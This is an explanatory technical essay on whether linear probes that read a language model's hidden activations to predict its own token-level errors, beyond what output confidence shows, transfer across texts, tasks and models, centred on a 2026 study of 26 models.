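# Whether probes that read a language model's decision quality transfer to other texts, tasks and models

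## What a quality probe reads and what it means for one to transfer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network without changing the network. Most probes for language models detect a property of the text, such as the tense of a verb or whether a request is harmful. Some instead measure the quality of the model's own predictions. Their score should rise where the model predicts badly, even when the model is confident. Such a probe takes almost no compute to run, but researchers must first fit it on data from one model and one kind of text. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well it transfers, meaning how well it still works on other texts, tasks and models.

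The fullest evidence comes from *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), an independent researcher's study of 26 language models. Carmichael applies fitted probes, with their weights unchanged, to new text and new tasks within the same model, but never to another model. To compare models, he fits a new probe in each one.

### From a sentence to a probe score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The capital of Australia is", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives "Sydney" 0.60, "Canberra" 0.30, and divides the remaining 0.10 among the other tokens. Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, 0.60. This measure is called max softmax, after the softmax function, which turns the model's raw scores into probabilities.

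Confidence is available as soon as the model has run, but the next-token loss depends on which token follows in the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the text continues with "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.30, about 1.20. If it continues with "Sydney", the loss is about 0.51. Confidence is the same in both cases, so confidence alone can't distinguish them. A quality probe is useful to the extent that it can distinguish them before anyone has seen the next token.

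A language model turns its input into output probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers for every token position, adds something to it and passes it on. The running total is the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it at a given token and layer as the token's input embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. The numbers in the resulting vector are the activations, and their count is the model's width, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 32B. In the example, the vector of interest is at the word "is", because the model predicts the next token from that position.

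A linear probe multiplies each activation (h) by a weight (w), sums the products and adds a constant (b), which gives the score w·h + b. For the smallest GPT-2, the weights and constant are 769 adjustable numbers in total. Fitting the probe means choosing these numbers so that tokens with one label score high and tokens with the other score low. Carmichael labels each token by whether its loss is above or below the loss predicted from the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector.

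Two statistics recur in the results. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of tokens by probe score matches their order by loss, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Only the order counts, so the arbitrary scale of a probe's scores doesn't matter. In the smallest GPT-2, Carmichael found a rank correlation of 0.514 between score and loss, and a partial correlation of 0.289 after controlling for confidence and activation length. When the label is yes or no, researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.8 means that the probe puts four out of five such pairs in the right order.

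### The quality of a token, an answer and a model

"Quality" can refer to a single token, a whole answer or a whole model, and a probe that works for one may be useless for another.

For a token, quality means how well the model predicted what came next, whether or not the prediction was true. If a text reads "The capital of Australia is a planned city", a model that put nearly all its probability on "Canberra" after "is" has a high loss at the word "a", even though its guess wasn't false. On a web page that wrongly names Sydney as the capital, a model that predicts "Sydney" has a low loss. Carmichael uses "decision quality" in this narrow sense, for the part of the loss that confidence and activation length don't explain, and says it doesn't mean correct reasoning or semantic truth.

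For an answer, quality means that the model's full reply to a question is right. Someone has to grade each answer and give it a single label. Carmichael scores an answer by averaging the probe's score over all the tokens the model generates. This is crude, because a wrong answer may go wrong at only one token, such as the name of a city, in an otherwise well-predicted sentence. Other researchers train the probe on answer-level labels from the start, but these labels need care too. Sadeghi and Becker put 4,000 trivia questions to a model and collected six answers to each, one produced by always taking the most likely token and five sampled at random. Their probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated any answer, and is trained to predict whether at least one of the six is correct. A question can therefore count as positive even if the model's main answer to it was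 wrong. They add that the label shows whether the model can reach a correct answer under this way of sampling, not whether it has the fact.

The quality of a model or checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training) is an average, such as a benchmark score or the perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean loss and is better when lower. A better model doesn't always have more readable errors. Carmichael compared two models from Pythia, a suite of open models trained on a common recipe for research. The 1.4-billion-parameter model finished training with a better perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter model (18.4 against 20.6), but its errors were less readable (a partial correlation of 0.106 against 0.246). One pair can't show how often this happens, but it rules out using a benchmark ranking as a stand-in for readability.

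### Frozen, refitted and mapped probes

Testing a frozen probe means changing the text or the task while keeping the probe's weights and the model the same. Carmichael fits probes on WikiText-103, a corpus of edited Wikipedia articles, and applies them unchanged to C4, a corpus of filtered web pages, and to question answering. He reports the C4 result "across five families" of models. He fits a separate probe for every model and tests it within that model, so the result does not show transfer between models.

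Refitting a probe means fitting a new one in another model by the same procedure, so only the method transfers. A successful refit shows that the second model also has a readable signal, but not whether the original probe's weights would have found it. Refitting is fairly easy for token loss because the text supplies the labels. One runs the model and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. Carmichael mostly used 350 tokens per unit of width, or about 270,000 tokens for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.8 million for the widest models he tested. Graded answers take more work to obtain, so reusing a probe of answer quality saves more.

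A researcher can transfer a probe from one model to another by running the same unlabelled sentences through both, estimating a map between the two sets of activations, and applying that map to the probe's weights. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, needed only 600 sentences for this. Decision quality is harder to transfer this way because the correct labels can change with the model. A larger model may easily predict a token, such as "Canberra", that a smaller one gets wrong, whereas whether a prompt contains an attack doesn't depend on which model reads it. Alpman and Altun found that their mapped probes remained accurate when the label depended on the prompt alone, but lost accuracy when it depended on how the receiving model behaved.

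Moving a probe to another model requires a map between the two models' activations, because a probe's weights are meaningful only for the activations they were fitted to. The models often differ in width. Carmichael's Pythia models range from 512 to 5,120, and a probe with 512 weights can't be applied to 5,120 activations. Even when the widths match, as they do for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at 4,096, there is no reason to expect the 17th activation in one model to be related to the 17th in the other.

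The reason is a symmetry in the architecture. One can rotate all the activations between a transformer's blocks and cancel the rotation in the weight matrices that read from and write to them, so that the output stays exactly the same. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses this freedom to compress models, sketches the proof. The model's output therefore doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but a probe's scores do. For example, in a model of width two, a probe with weights (1, 0) scores two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (1, 0) as 3 and 1, so the first token ranks higher. Rotating the space by 90 degrees changes the activations to (−1, 3) and (0, 1). With the weight matrices adjusted, the model's output is the same as before, but the old probe now gives −1 and 0, which reverses the ranking. Rotating the probe as well, to (0, 1), restores the scores of 3 and 1.

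The symmetry is exact for models that normalise activations by dividing by their length, but the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Individual coordinates also carry more meaning in practice than the theory predicts. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights in training. Copying a probe between models is still unsafe, because their special axes may differ.

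*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested transfer between nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models with the same architecture but different random seeds. It used a sparse autoencoder rather than a quality probe. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of features. When fitted to one model and applied to another, it did worse than predicting the average activation every time. A single rotation, estimated from one batch of text, brought its share of explained variance back to within 0.025 of the original. So direct copying fails even between models that differ only in their seed, at least at this small size. McCann leaves open whether the result holds for models above 10 billion parameters.

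### Where probing comes from, and what a probe can't show

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name comes from image recognition, where Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of a trained network. They compared these classifiers to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Later layers of such a network can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract. A high probe score therefore shows that information is easy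 to extract, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is missing.

A probe's high score doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one encoder's output with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. After training on the same amount of ordinary data, the figure was 82.9%. Much of the information had come from the pretrained word embeddings and remained after training. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested use more directly by deleting a property from the activations and checking whether word prediction got worse, and found that high probe accuracy did not guarantee that it would.

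Recent models still show a gap between what a probe detects and what affects the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma 2 9B into features and studied a probe for true and false statements. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing a set aligned only with the probe flipped 6%. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects a concept differed from the one that best changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations.

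*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports the case closest to confident error. On trials where a model chose the wrong answer from about fifty candidates, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time.

Carmichael accepts the same limit. His measure covers what a linear readout can extract, whether or not the model uses it. This limit matters less for a monitor than for an explanation, because an alarm that goes off at the right moments is useful even if the model doesn't use the signal behind it. But it matters a lot for transfer. A direction may track high loss in Wikipedia articles only because it tracks something that happens to accompany high loss there, such as rare names or the start of a list. If that link breaks on a web page, the frozen probe fails, and its score on Wikipedia would not have predicted the failure.

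## How a probe is built to read errors that confidence misses

A probe trained only to predict high loss would mostly learn to recognise low confidence, because loss is usually high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Such a probe would be of little use, since running the model already gives its confidence. Carmichael therefore removes the influence of confidence from both the labels he uses to fit the probe and the score he gives it.

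### From token losses to labels

He first runs the model over text from WikiText-103. At each token position he records the loss ℓ, the confidence c, the activation vector h at a given layer, and the activation norm n = ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …), which is the length of h.

He then fits a linear regression, choosing b₀, b₁ and b₂ so that the predicted loss

ℓ̂ = b₀ + b₁c + b₂n

comes as close as possible to the actual losses in squared error. The residual, e = ℓ − ℓ̂, is the part of the loss that confidence and norm leave unexplained. A token gets the label 1 if its residual is positive and 0 if it isn't.

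In the example of Australia's capital, suppose that the regression, leaving out the norm, is ℓ̂ = 5 − 5c (the coefficients are invented). With a confidence of 0.60, the predicted loss is 2.0. The losses for "Sydney" (0.51) and "Canberra" (1.20) are both lower, so either continuation gives a negative residual and the label 0. If the text continues with "a", to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61 and the label is 1. At another position, the model might have a confidence of 0.95, which gives a predicted loss of 0.25. A continuation with a probability of 0.02 would then have a loss of 3.91 and a residual of 3.66. The probe is meant to find confident errors like this one, but the label keeps only the residual's sign, so training treats a residual of 3.66 the same as one of 0.01.

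The label depends on which token comes next, but the probe reads the activations before that token appears. Two positions with nearly identical activations can therefore get opposite labels. Even an ideal probe could learn only where a positive residual is more likely, which is one reason the correlations in this work stay well below 1.

### Fitting the probe and choosing a layer

Carmichael fits a linear probe, s = w·h + b, to separate the tokens labelled 1 from those labelled 0. He does this at every layer, using one random seed to set the probe's initial weights, and keeps the layer with the best score. He then refits the probe at that layer with seven other seeds and reports the average, so that lucky initial weights in the layer search don't raise the reported score.

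Picking the best of many layers and reporting its score on the same validation text still biases the score upward, though the bias seems small. In every model but Gemma 3 1B, the scores of the three best layers differ by less than 0.015. Scores on a separate test split differ from the validation scores by about 5% on average. The largest gap is in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the score falls from 0.275 on validation to 0.236 on test.

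In GPT-2 124M, the smallest GPT-2, the probe works best at the eighth of twelve layers. But a probe at the first layer already scores about 0.19 on the measure described below, when the model has done little more than look up the current token and its neighbours. Some of what the probe reads may therefore be simple, such as which words tend to come before surprising tokens. Carmichael tested one version of this idea by controlling for how surprising each token is given only the token before it, and this did not account for the signal.

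### Scoring the probe with confidence held fixed

A rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss would still give the probe credit for tracking confidence. The partial correlation takes that credit away. With a single control, it is

ρ(s, ℓ | c) = [ρ(s, ℓ) − ρ(s, c) · ρ(ℓ, c)] / √[(1 − ρ(s, c)²) · (1 − ρ(ℓ, c)²)]

where each ρ on the right is an ordinary rank correlation (Spearman's). The product in the numerator is the correlation one would expect between score and loss if they had nothing in common except confidence. The denominator rescales what is left, since part of the variation in both quantities has gone.

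The raw correlation between a probe's score and the loss is a poor guide to what the probe adds to confidence. Suppose that this correlation is 0.51, and that confidence has a correlation of −0.5 with the score and −0.7 with the loss. The product of the last two is 0.35, so the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.51 − 0.35 = 0.16. The denominator is √(0.75 × 0.51), or about 0.62, which gives a partial correlation of about 0.26, half the raw figure. Ranking the tokens by low confidence alone would give a raw correlation of 0.70, higher than the probe's 0.51, but would add no new information.

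Applying the formula a second time, with partial correlations in place of the ordinary ones, controls for the norm as well. The result, ρ_partial, is Carmichael's main measure, and he calls a model's value on it the model's observability. In GPT-2 124M, the correlation falls from 0.514 to 0.289, and nearly all of that reduction comes from controlling for confidence. In Qwen 2.5 7B, controlling for the norm alone lowers the raw correlation only from 0.650 to 0.646, while controlling for confidence alone lowers it to 0.236.

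Across 14 models, the two controls reduce the raw correlation by 60.3% on average. Carmichael's code calculates the percentage drop for each model and then averages the percentages. The drop is 44% for GPT-2 124M and 63% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A study that reports only the raw correlation may therefore overstate what its probe adds by a factor of two or more. Because these percentages are ratios of correlation coefficients, they don't measure how much of the probe's information came from confidence.

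Carmichael sorts models with two thresholds. He treats 0.15 as a detection floor and calls a model collapsed if no measured layer scores above it and the output-controlled residual described below is near zero. He calls a model healthy if it scores 0.21 or more. That higher threshold is the lowest score among his readable Pythia models, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.38 after rounding, so its only basis is this sample. Gemma 3 4B, at 0.191, lies between the two thresholds.

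### Controlling for the last layer

Confidence is one number, and the model's output contains much more. Carmichael therefore adds a stronger control. He trains a small neural network, g, to predict the token loss from the activations of the model's last layer, from which the model computes its output probabilities. The output-controlled residual is the partial correlation that survives when this prediction joins the list of controls:

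r_OC = ρ(s, ℓ | c, n, g(h_last))

If the middle-layer probe only reads information that is also present in the last layer, g should be able to recover it there, and r_OC should fall to about zero. In GPT-2 124M it is 0.140, just under half of ρ_partial. Carmichael concludes that the middle layer holds information about coming errors that his output-side predictors don't recover. The first version of his study reported an r_OC of 0.099, from a raw correlation of 0.549, so the sign of r_OC is more reliable than its exact size.

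The conclusion is plausible because the last layer has a narrower function than the middle ones. It supplies the next-token probabilities, and a transformer doesn't need to keep anything there that doesn't affect them. But r_OC is only as reliable as the predictor g. If g misses information in the last layer, r_OC counts that information as missing from the output. Carmichael tested whether g was too small by widening it from 64 to 512 units for Qwen 2.5 7B, which made almost no difference. But g can also fail because it has too little data or a noisy target, and adding units doesn't fix either problem.

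### Checks against an artificial signal

A procedure this long might produce a positive score even when there is no signal, so Carmichael shuffled the labels at random and fitted the probe again. In GPT-2 124M the score dropped to about zero. In Pythia 1.4B, where ρ_partial with the real labels is only 0.106, ten shuffles averaged −0.002 and the highest reached 0.051. Even a score below the detection floor can therefore reflect a real association between activations and loss, and "collapse" is best read as a signal too weak to be useful.

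The shuffle test can't show what the real labels measure. It also doesn't replace scoring a random head (a probe with untrained weights), because the shape of the activations can sometimes produce a high score without any fitting.

Confidence and norm enter the labels through the regression and are also controls in the score, so the probe might succeed only because the target and the test share a formula. Carmichael replies that if the formula produced the signal, it should do so for any activations, but the results vary widely with the activations. Probes succeed in some models and fail in others, and in most of the models he tried they fail when he fits them on C4. Simple hand-designed statistics of the activations don't predict the labels either.

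The regression could also leak information if it fit chance patterns in the tokens later used to train the probe. The first version of the study listed fitting the regression on a separate split as an untested refinement, and the revised version includes it. Any leak could hardly be large, because only three coefficients are fit on hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A more serious possibility is that the relation between loss and confidence is curved. A linear control would then leave a pattern in the residuals that depends on confidence alone, and the probe could learn it. But when Carmichael replaced the linear control with a small neural network that took the same two inputs, ρ_partial rose from 0.240 to 0.259 in Qwen 2.5 7B and stayed about the same in GPT-2 124M. So the leftover signal in these models isn't a curved function of confidence and norm.

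He also tried more flexible probes. A two-layer neural network, with its settings chosen on held-out text, scored 0.295 in Qwen 2.5 7B against 0.244 for the linear probe, and the gain did not exceed 0.07 in any healthy model. The network also found little where the linear probe did. When he replaced the 768 activations of GPT-2 124M with 24,576 features from a sparse autoencoder, the probe did slightly worse despite having 32 times as many inputs. A linear probe on the raw activations thus captures most of what these methods can detect, and its simplicity is an advantage for transfer because it has fewer ways to adapt to the peculiarities of one corpus.

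### How much text the probe needs

Carmichael's standard budget of 350 tokens per unit of width, which he calls examples per dimension, was too small for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has a width of 896. He fitted probes at seven budgets between 150 and 1,000 examples per dimension. ρ_partial stayed at about 0.15 up to 450 (about 400,000 tokens), then rose to 0.215 at 600, 0.232 at 800 and 0.248 at 1,000. At the standard budget, this model would have scored at the detection floor, and a reader might have concluded that it had no usable signal. Carmichael reports the figure for 600 in his comparison of models.

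Comparing seeds did not reveal this, because the seven probes trained on 150 examples per dimension all learned from the same tokens and differed only in their starting weights. Fitting a linear classifier from different starting weights leads to nearly the same answer, so the probes shared whatever error came from having too little text. The standard deviation of their scores was only 0.005, which shows that the fitting procedure is stable but not whether more text would change the answer.

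Resampling the documents is more informative, but it doesn't settle the question either. Carmichael did this 30 times for Qwen 2.5 7B and found a 95% interval from 0.215 to 0.270. That interval shows how much the score varies with the choice of documents at a fixed budget. If the budget is too small, the scores from all the samples will be too low. This can only be detected by testing a series of growing budgets, as with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and a careful user would check that the score has leveled off before calling a model unreadable.

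The curve is odd because a linear classifier's accuracy normally improves gradually with more data, but here accuracy barely changed as the data tripled, and then it jumped. More tokens can also mean more training steps, so the training procedure may be part of the cause. Carmichael leaves open how the threshold depends on the absolute number of tokens. He points out that two of the collapsed models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, each had more than a million tokens and still scored about 0.09. Pythia 1B and 1.4B had equal token budgets because they are equally wide, yet only the larger one collapsed. A shortage of text is therefore an unlikely explanation for the collapses, but the threshold has been measured in only one model and could be different in others.

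### Whether confidence is the right thing to control for

The checks so far take it for granted that maximum probability is a fair summary of how uncertain the model is. There is an obvious rival. The entropy of the output distribution,

H = −Σ p ln p,

adds up over the whole vocabulary, so it depends on how the model divides the probability that its favourite token doesn't get. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023), a study of reading behaviour, defines it as the expected surprisal of the next word. Surprisal is another name for token loss, so the entropy is the model's own forecast of its loss. The forecast can be wrong. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls a model entropy-calibrated when the two agree on average, and cites earlier work in which entropy drifted above the loss as models generated longer texts. Still, if the aim is to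 find losses that the output doesn't predict, entropy is the natural thing to control for.

Two predictions can have the same confidence, measured as maximum probability, but very different entropies. If a model gives one token 0.60 and a second token 0.40, the entropy is 0.67. If it gives one token 0.60 and spreads the remaining 0.40 evenly over forty others, the entropy is 2.15, so the expected loss under the model's own distribution is more than three times as high. A probe that can tell these cases apart will have a positive ρ_partial, even though the output probabilities alone are enough to tell them apart.

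That effect can be large enough to matter. For example, a probe might read only entropy, with some noise, so that its score has a correlation of 0.7 with entropy. If loss has a correlation of 0.75 with entropy, confidence has one of −0.85, and the probe's score, loss and confidence are not otherwise linked, the formula gives a partial correlation of about 0.24 between the score and loss after controlling for confidence. The probe would count as healthy on Carmichael's scale, even though it would provide no information beyond what the output reveals.

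Carmichael ran the test on real probes by adding entropy to his two standard controls:

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

When entropy is added to the standard controls, GPT-2 124M keeps most of its signal, but Qwen 2.5 7B loses more than half of what those controls had left and falls to 0.103, below the study's floor of 0.15. Pythia 410M, one of the collapsed models, scores about the same without the entropy control. These comparisons are a little unfair to Qwen, because Carmichael set the floor with the standard controls in mind, and adding entropy also lowers Pythia 410M's score, to 0.035. Qwen is still the more readable of the two. But whether a model counts as healthy depends on which summary of the output one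 controls for, and the usual choice gives higher scores.

Carmichael accepts that the probe partly reads the shape of the output distribution as well as its peak. He also controlled for confidence, entropy, token frequency and the activation's distance from the average, all at the same time, in GPT-2 124M. Together they accounted for about two-thirds of the raw signal. The share he could assign to each varied a lot with the order in which he added them, because confidence and entropy overlap so heavily.

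A positive ρ_partial shows that the probe carries information about the loss that the maximum probability and the norm don't contain. It doesn't establish that this information is independent of the output as a whole. That broader claim depends on r_OC, which controls for a predictor that reads the last layer. The model computes its whole output distribution from that layer, so the predictor has access to the entropy and every other feature of the distribution. In GPT-2 124M, this control works reasonably well. It leaves a correlation of 0.140, compared with 0.211 after controlling for entropy, so it removes more than the entropy control does.

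The last-layer control works less well in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the first version of the study, r_OC for that model was about 0.13, whereas controlling for entropy left 0.103. The last layer determines the entropy exactly, so an ideal last-layer predictor would remove at least as much as entropy does. The small network must therefore have missed some of what the entropy formula gets from the same activations. This isn't very surprising, because the network had to learn from noisy losses what the formula computes by summing over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. A positive r_OC can thus include information that was already in the output. Controlling for entropy and the last-layer prediction together would be a stricter test.

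Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that claims that one measure adds information beyond another are often wrong when the control measures its target imperfectly. In some of their simulations the rate of false claims came close to 100%, and it was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures. Their concern was psychology, where a questionnaire stands in for a trait, but the problem also applies here. Confidence can be read off exactly, but it is an imperfect stand-in for everything the output reveals about the coming loss, and the samples run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A narrow error bar around a positive ρ_partial or r_OC is therefore little evidence that a probe adds information beyond the output. The size of the remaining correlation, and how much it shrinks with a better control,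 are more informative.

Output confidence is also a strong baseline for judging whole answers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for hallucinations (fluent but false answers) with measures of output confidence, and confidence did better in every model above 410 million parameters. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) predicted whether generated computer code was correct. In DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 and token entropy reached 0.838. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe reached 0.677 and the log-probability of the generated code reached 0.703.

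*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares a probe for a model's sensitivity to misleading shortcuts in physics problems with an entropy baseline that is also fitted to the labels. The probe was ahead by 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so 135 families of problems weren't enough to separate the two. The same probe had beaten baselines built on the wording of the problems by a wide margin. The study recommends a fitted, paired comparison of this kind as the default because practitioners can use it to judge whether reading the activations is worth the access it requires.

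Two signals with the same AUROC may still catch different errors. Partial correlations are better suited to finding such a difference, provided that the controls are good. Probes can also work before there is an answer whose confidence could be measured. The hallucination probes in *Detection Without Correction* could raise a flag before the model had generated anything.

A probe's usefulness can also depend on whether it compares answers to different questions or to the same one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little to answer length, token confidence and question difficulty for predicting which questions a model would get right. They could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is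 constant and therefore doesn't help.

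## Why probes fitted on web text fail where Wikipedia-fitted probes carry over

Carmichael fitted probes on WikiText-103 in seven models and applied them, with their weights unchanged, to web pages from C4. He also fitted new probes on C4 and tested them on the same kind of text. In most of the models, the new probes scored about zero, while the Wikipedia-fitted probes kept roughly half to three-quarters of their signal.

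### Scores on C4

The figures below are partial correlations between probe score and token loss, with confidence and activation norm held fixed.

| Model | WikiText probe on WikiText | WikiText probe on C4 | C4 probe on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.155 | −0.010 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.223 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.159 | −0.046 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.190 | −0.021 |
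| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.191 | −0.029 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.041 | −0.033 |

The seventh model, Gemma 3 1B, had frozen-probe scores of 0.444 on C4 and 0.388 on WikiText in the first version of the study. The revised version cut the WikiText score to 0.216, so the C4 figure isn't comparable with the others. Among the six models in the table, every frozen C4 score except that of Llama 3.2 3B lies between 0.155 and 0.192, above the study's detection floor of 0.15 but below its healthy range, which starts at 0.21. The lowest of these scores are too close to the floor to count as clearly above it.

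The healthy range comes from Pythia models scored on WikiText, but the highest correlation a probe can reach depends on how predictable the losses are in a given text. If web pages contain more unpredictable tokens, such as prices and usernames, even the best possible probe will score lower on them than on WikiText. Scores below the healthy range on web text therefore don't show that all these models are mediocre there.

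Comparison with a good C4-fitted probe shows how much of the drop comes from the text and how much from the probe's direction, but Phi-3 Mini is the only model in the table that has one. Its WikiText-fitted probe scores 0.300 on WikiText and 0.192 on C4, a loss of 0.108. Its C4-fitted probe scores 0.223 on C4, so about 0.077 of the loss is associated with the change of text and only 0.031 with using a direction from the wrong corpus. On C4, the WikiText-fitted probe therefore does 86% as well as the C4-fitted one. The other models may be similar, but this comparison isn't possible for them because their C4-fitted probes failed.

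A model's WikiText score also poorly predicts how its frozen probe ranks on C4. Mistral 7B has the highest score on WikiText but the second lowest on C4, below both Qwen models. A model chosen because its errors are easy to read on Wikipedia could therefore be harder to monitor on web text than the alternatives.

### Python code and OpenWebText

The results for GPT-2 124M vary more. Its probe fitted on WikiText scored 0.289 on WikiText itself. The same probe scored 0.539 on Python code from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source functions, but only 0.086 on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages.

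Carmichael suggests that the probe reads how predictable a text's structure makes the next token. Code has many structural cues, including brackets to close, function signatures to complete and indentation to match. Its syntax is also cleaner than that of web pages, which may make the cues easier to read. The probe's score of about 0.19 at GPT-2's first layer, where only simple features of the text are available, fits this explanation.

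The score on code could also be higher because code mixes very easy tokens, such as indentation, with hard ones, such as new variable names. If half the tokens were easy and half were hard, and every easy token had a lower loss than every hard one, a probe that separated the two groups but couldn't rank tokens within them would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with loss. Controlling for confidence would remove much of this effect, but perhaps not all, because the control is linear. Repeating the nonlinear confidence control on code and scoring a random head there would show how much the 0.539 depends on this mix.

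Carmichael treats the OpenWebText result as the same pattern as the weaker transfer from WikiText to C4. But the OpenWebText score of 0.086 is only 30% of GPT-2's WikiText score, a smaller share than any model in the table keeps on C4. The drop is also odd because OpenWebText is a public reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from that collection. The probe therefore works better on articles left out of the model's training data than on text much like that data, so unfamiliar text can't explain the drop.

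Resemblance to Wikipedia doesn't predict the result either, since Python code looks much less like an encyclopedia than a web page does. The safest course is to test a frozen probe on the text where it will be used, which takes little compute when the target is token loss.

### Why fitting on C4 fails

The frozen probe's 0.19 on C4 shows that a direction with some signal exists. A new linear probe at the same layer could have learned the same weights but didn't, so its failure probably comes from how it was fitted.

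Carmichael attributes the failure to noisy labels. C4 is noisier and more varied than WikiText, so regressing loss on confidence and norm produces noisier residuals, which serve as the probe's labels. He argues that this prevents the probe from converging on a stable direction, even with the same number of tokens. He can't predict which models will avoid the problem, as Phi-3 Mini did.

Noise surely makes fitting harder, but it is doubtful that noise alone could reduce the score to zero. For a probe fitted by least squares, one can estimate how much of a weak signal survives. If the best direction has a correlation of ρ with the target, and there are k independent examples for each weight, the fitted probe's correlation on new text is about

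r = ρ² / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/k).

With ρ = 0.19 and the study's standard budget of k = 350, this gives 0.183, so the probe should lose almost none of its correlation. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, which makes the effective k smaller. But even k = 35 would give 0.143, and k would have to fall to about 2 to give 0.05. The calculation already accounts for noise in the losses, because the frozen probe's 0.19 is a correlation with those same noisy losses.

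The estimate is rough because Carmichael trains his probe on yes-or-no labels instead of fitting the residuals by least squares, but it makes a shortage of tokens an unlikely explanation. The one reason for caution is the sudden jump in his budget test on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which least squares wouldn't produce. He ran that test on WikiText, and repeating it on C4 would show whether a shortage of tokens is the cause.

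The choice of layer can't explain the failure either. Each model's layer was chosen by its score on WikiText, and another layer might suit web text better. But the frozen probe detects a signal at the same layer, so a bad choice could lower the C4 probe's score but couldn't reduce it to zero.

The remaining possible explanation is how losses are converted into binary labels. Consider ten tokens with the same confidence and norm. Nine have losses between 0.5 and 1.5, with an average of 1.0, and the tenth is part of a serial number and has a loss of 11. The average over all ten is 2.0, so a regression that predicts the average gives the tenth token the label 1 and the other nine the label 0. Without the tenth token, about half of the nine would have been labeled 1. The labels therefore no longer distinguish among the nine, but the rank correlation used to score the probe still depends on the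 order of all ten. If C4 has more of these extreme losses than WikiText, its labels will be more lopsided and less related to what the score measures.

Lopsided labels can also depend on confidence, because the regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with confidence but doesn't stop their signs from depending on it. In the earlier example, where the predicted loss was 5 − 5c, a well-calibrated model with a confidence of 0.95 is right 95% of the time. When it is right, its loss is below the prediction, so at most 5% of such positions get the label 1. At a confidence of 0.60, with "Sydney" and "Canberra" taking 90% of the probability between them, 10% of positions get that label. At 0.20, with the rest of the probability spread thinly over hundreds of tokens, 80% could. A probe can thus predict the labels quite well by detecting low confidence, which the regression was supposed to prevent.

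On WikiText, controlling for confidence removes most of the raw correlation in Qwen 2.5 7B, which suggests that the probe learned mostly confidence, despite the adjusted labels, but also something else. On C4, the probe may have learned only confidence, which would explain why the partial correlation there is close to zero.

This explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, Carmichael gives too much weight to the failure on C4 as evidence that his label formula doesn't create a signal by itself, because the formula may be what fails on web text.

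### How to tell the causes apart

Carmichael checked the regression split, the probe's flexibility and the token budget on WikiText, where fitting works. The C4 probes need checks of their own, and the simplest is to see how well they predict the labels they learned from. There are three likely outcomes:

- If a probe predicts the labels on its training pages but not on new pages, it has overfitted and needs more text.
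- If it can't predict them even on its training pages, the labels are too noisy or the training procedure has failed.
- If it predicts them on new pages as well, but its partial correlation with loss is still zero, the labels don't match the score.

The last outcome would support the conjecture about confidence, especially if the probe's raw correlation with loss were high.

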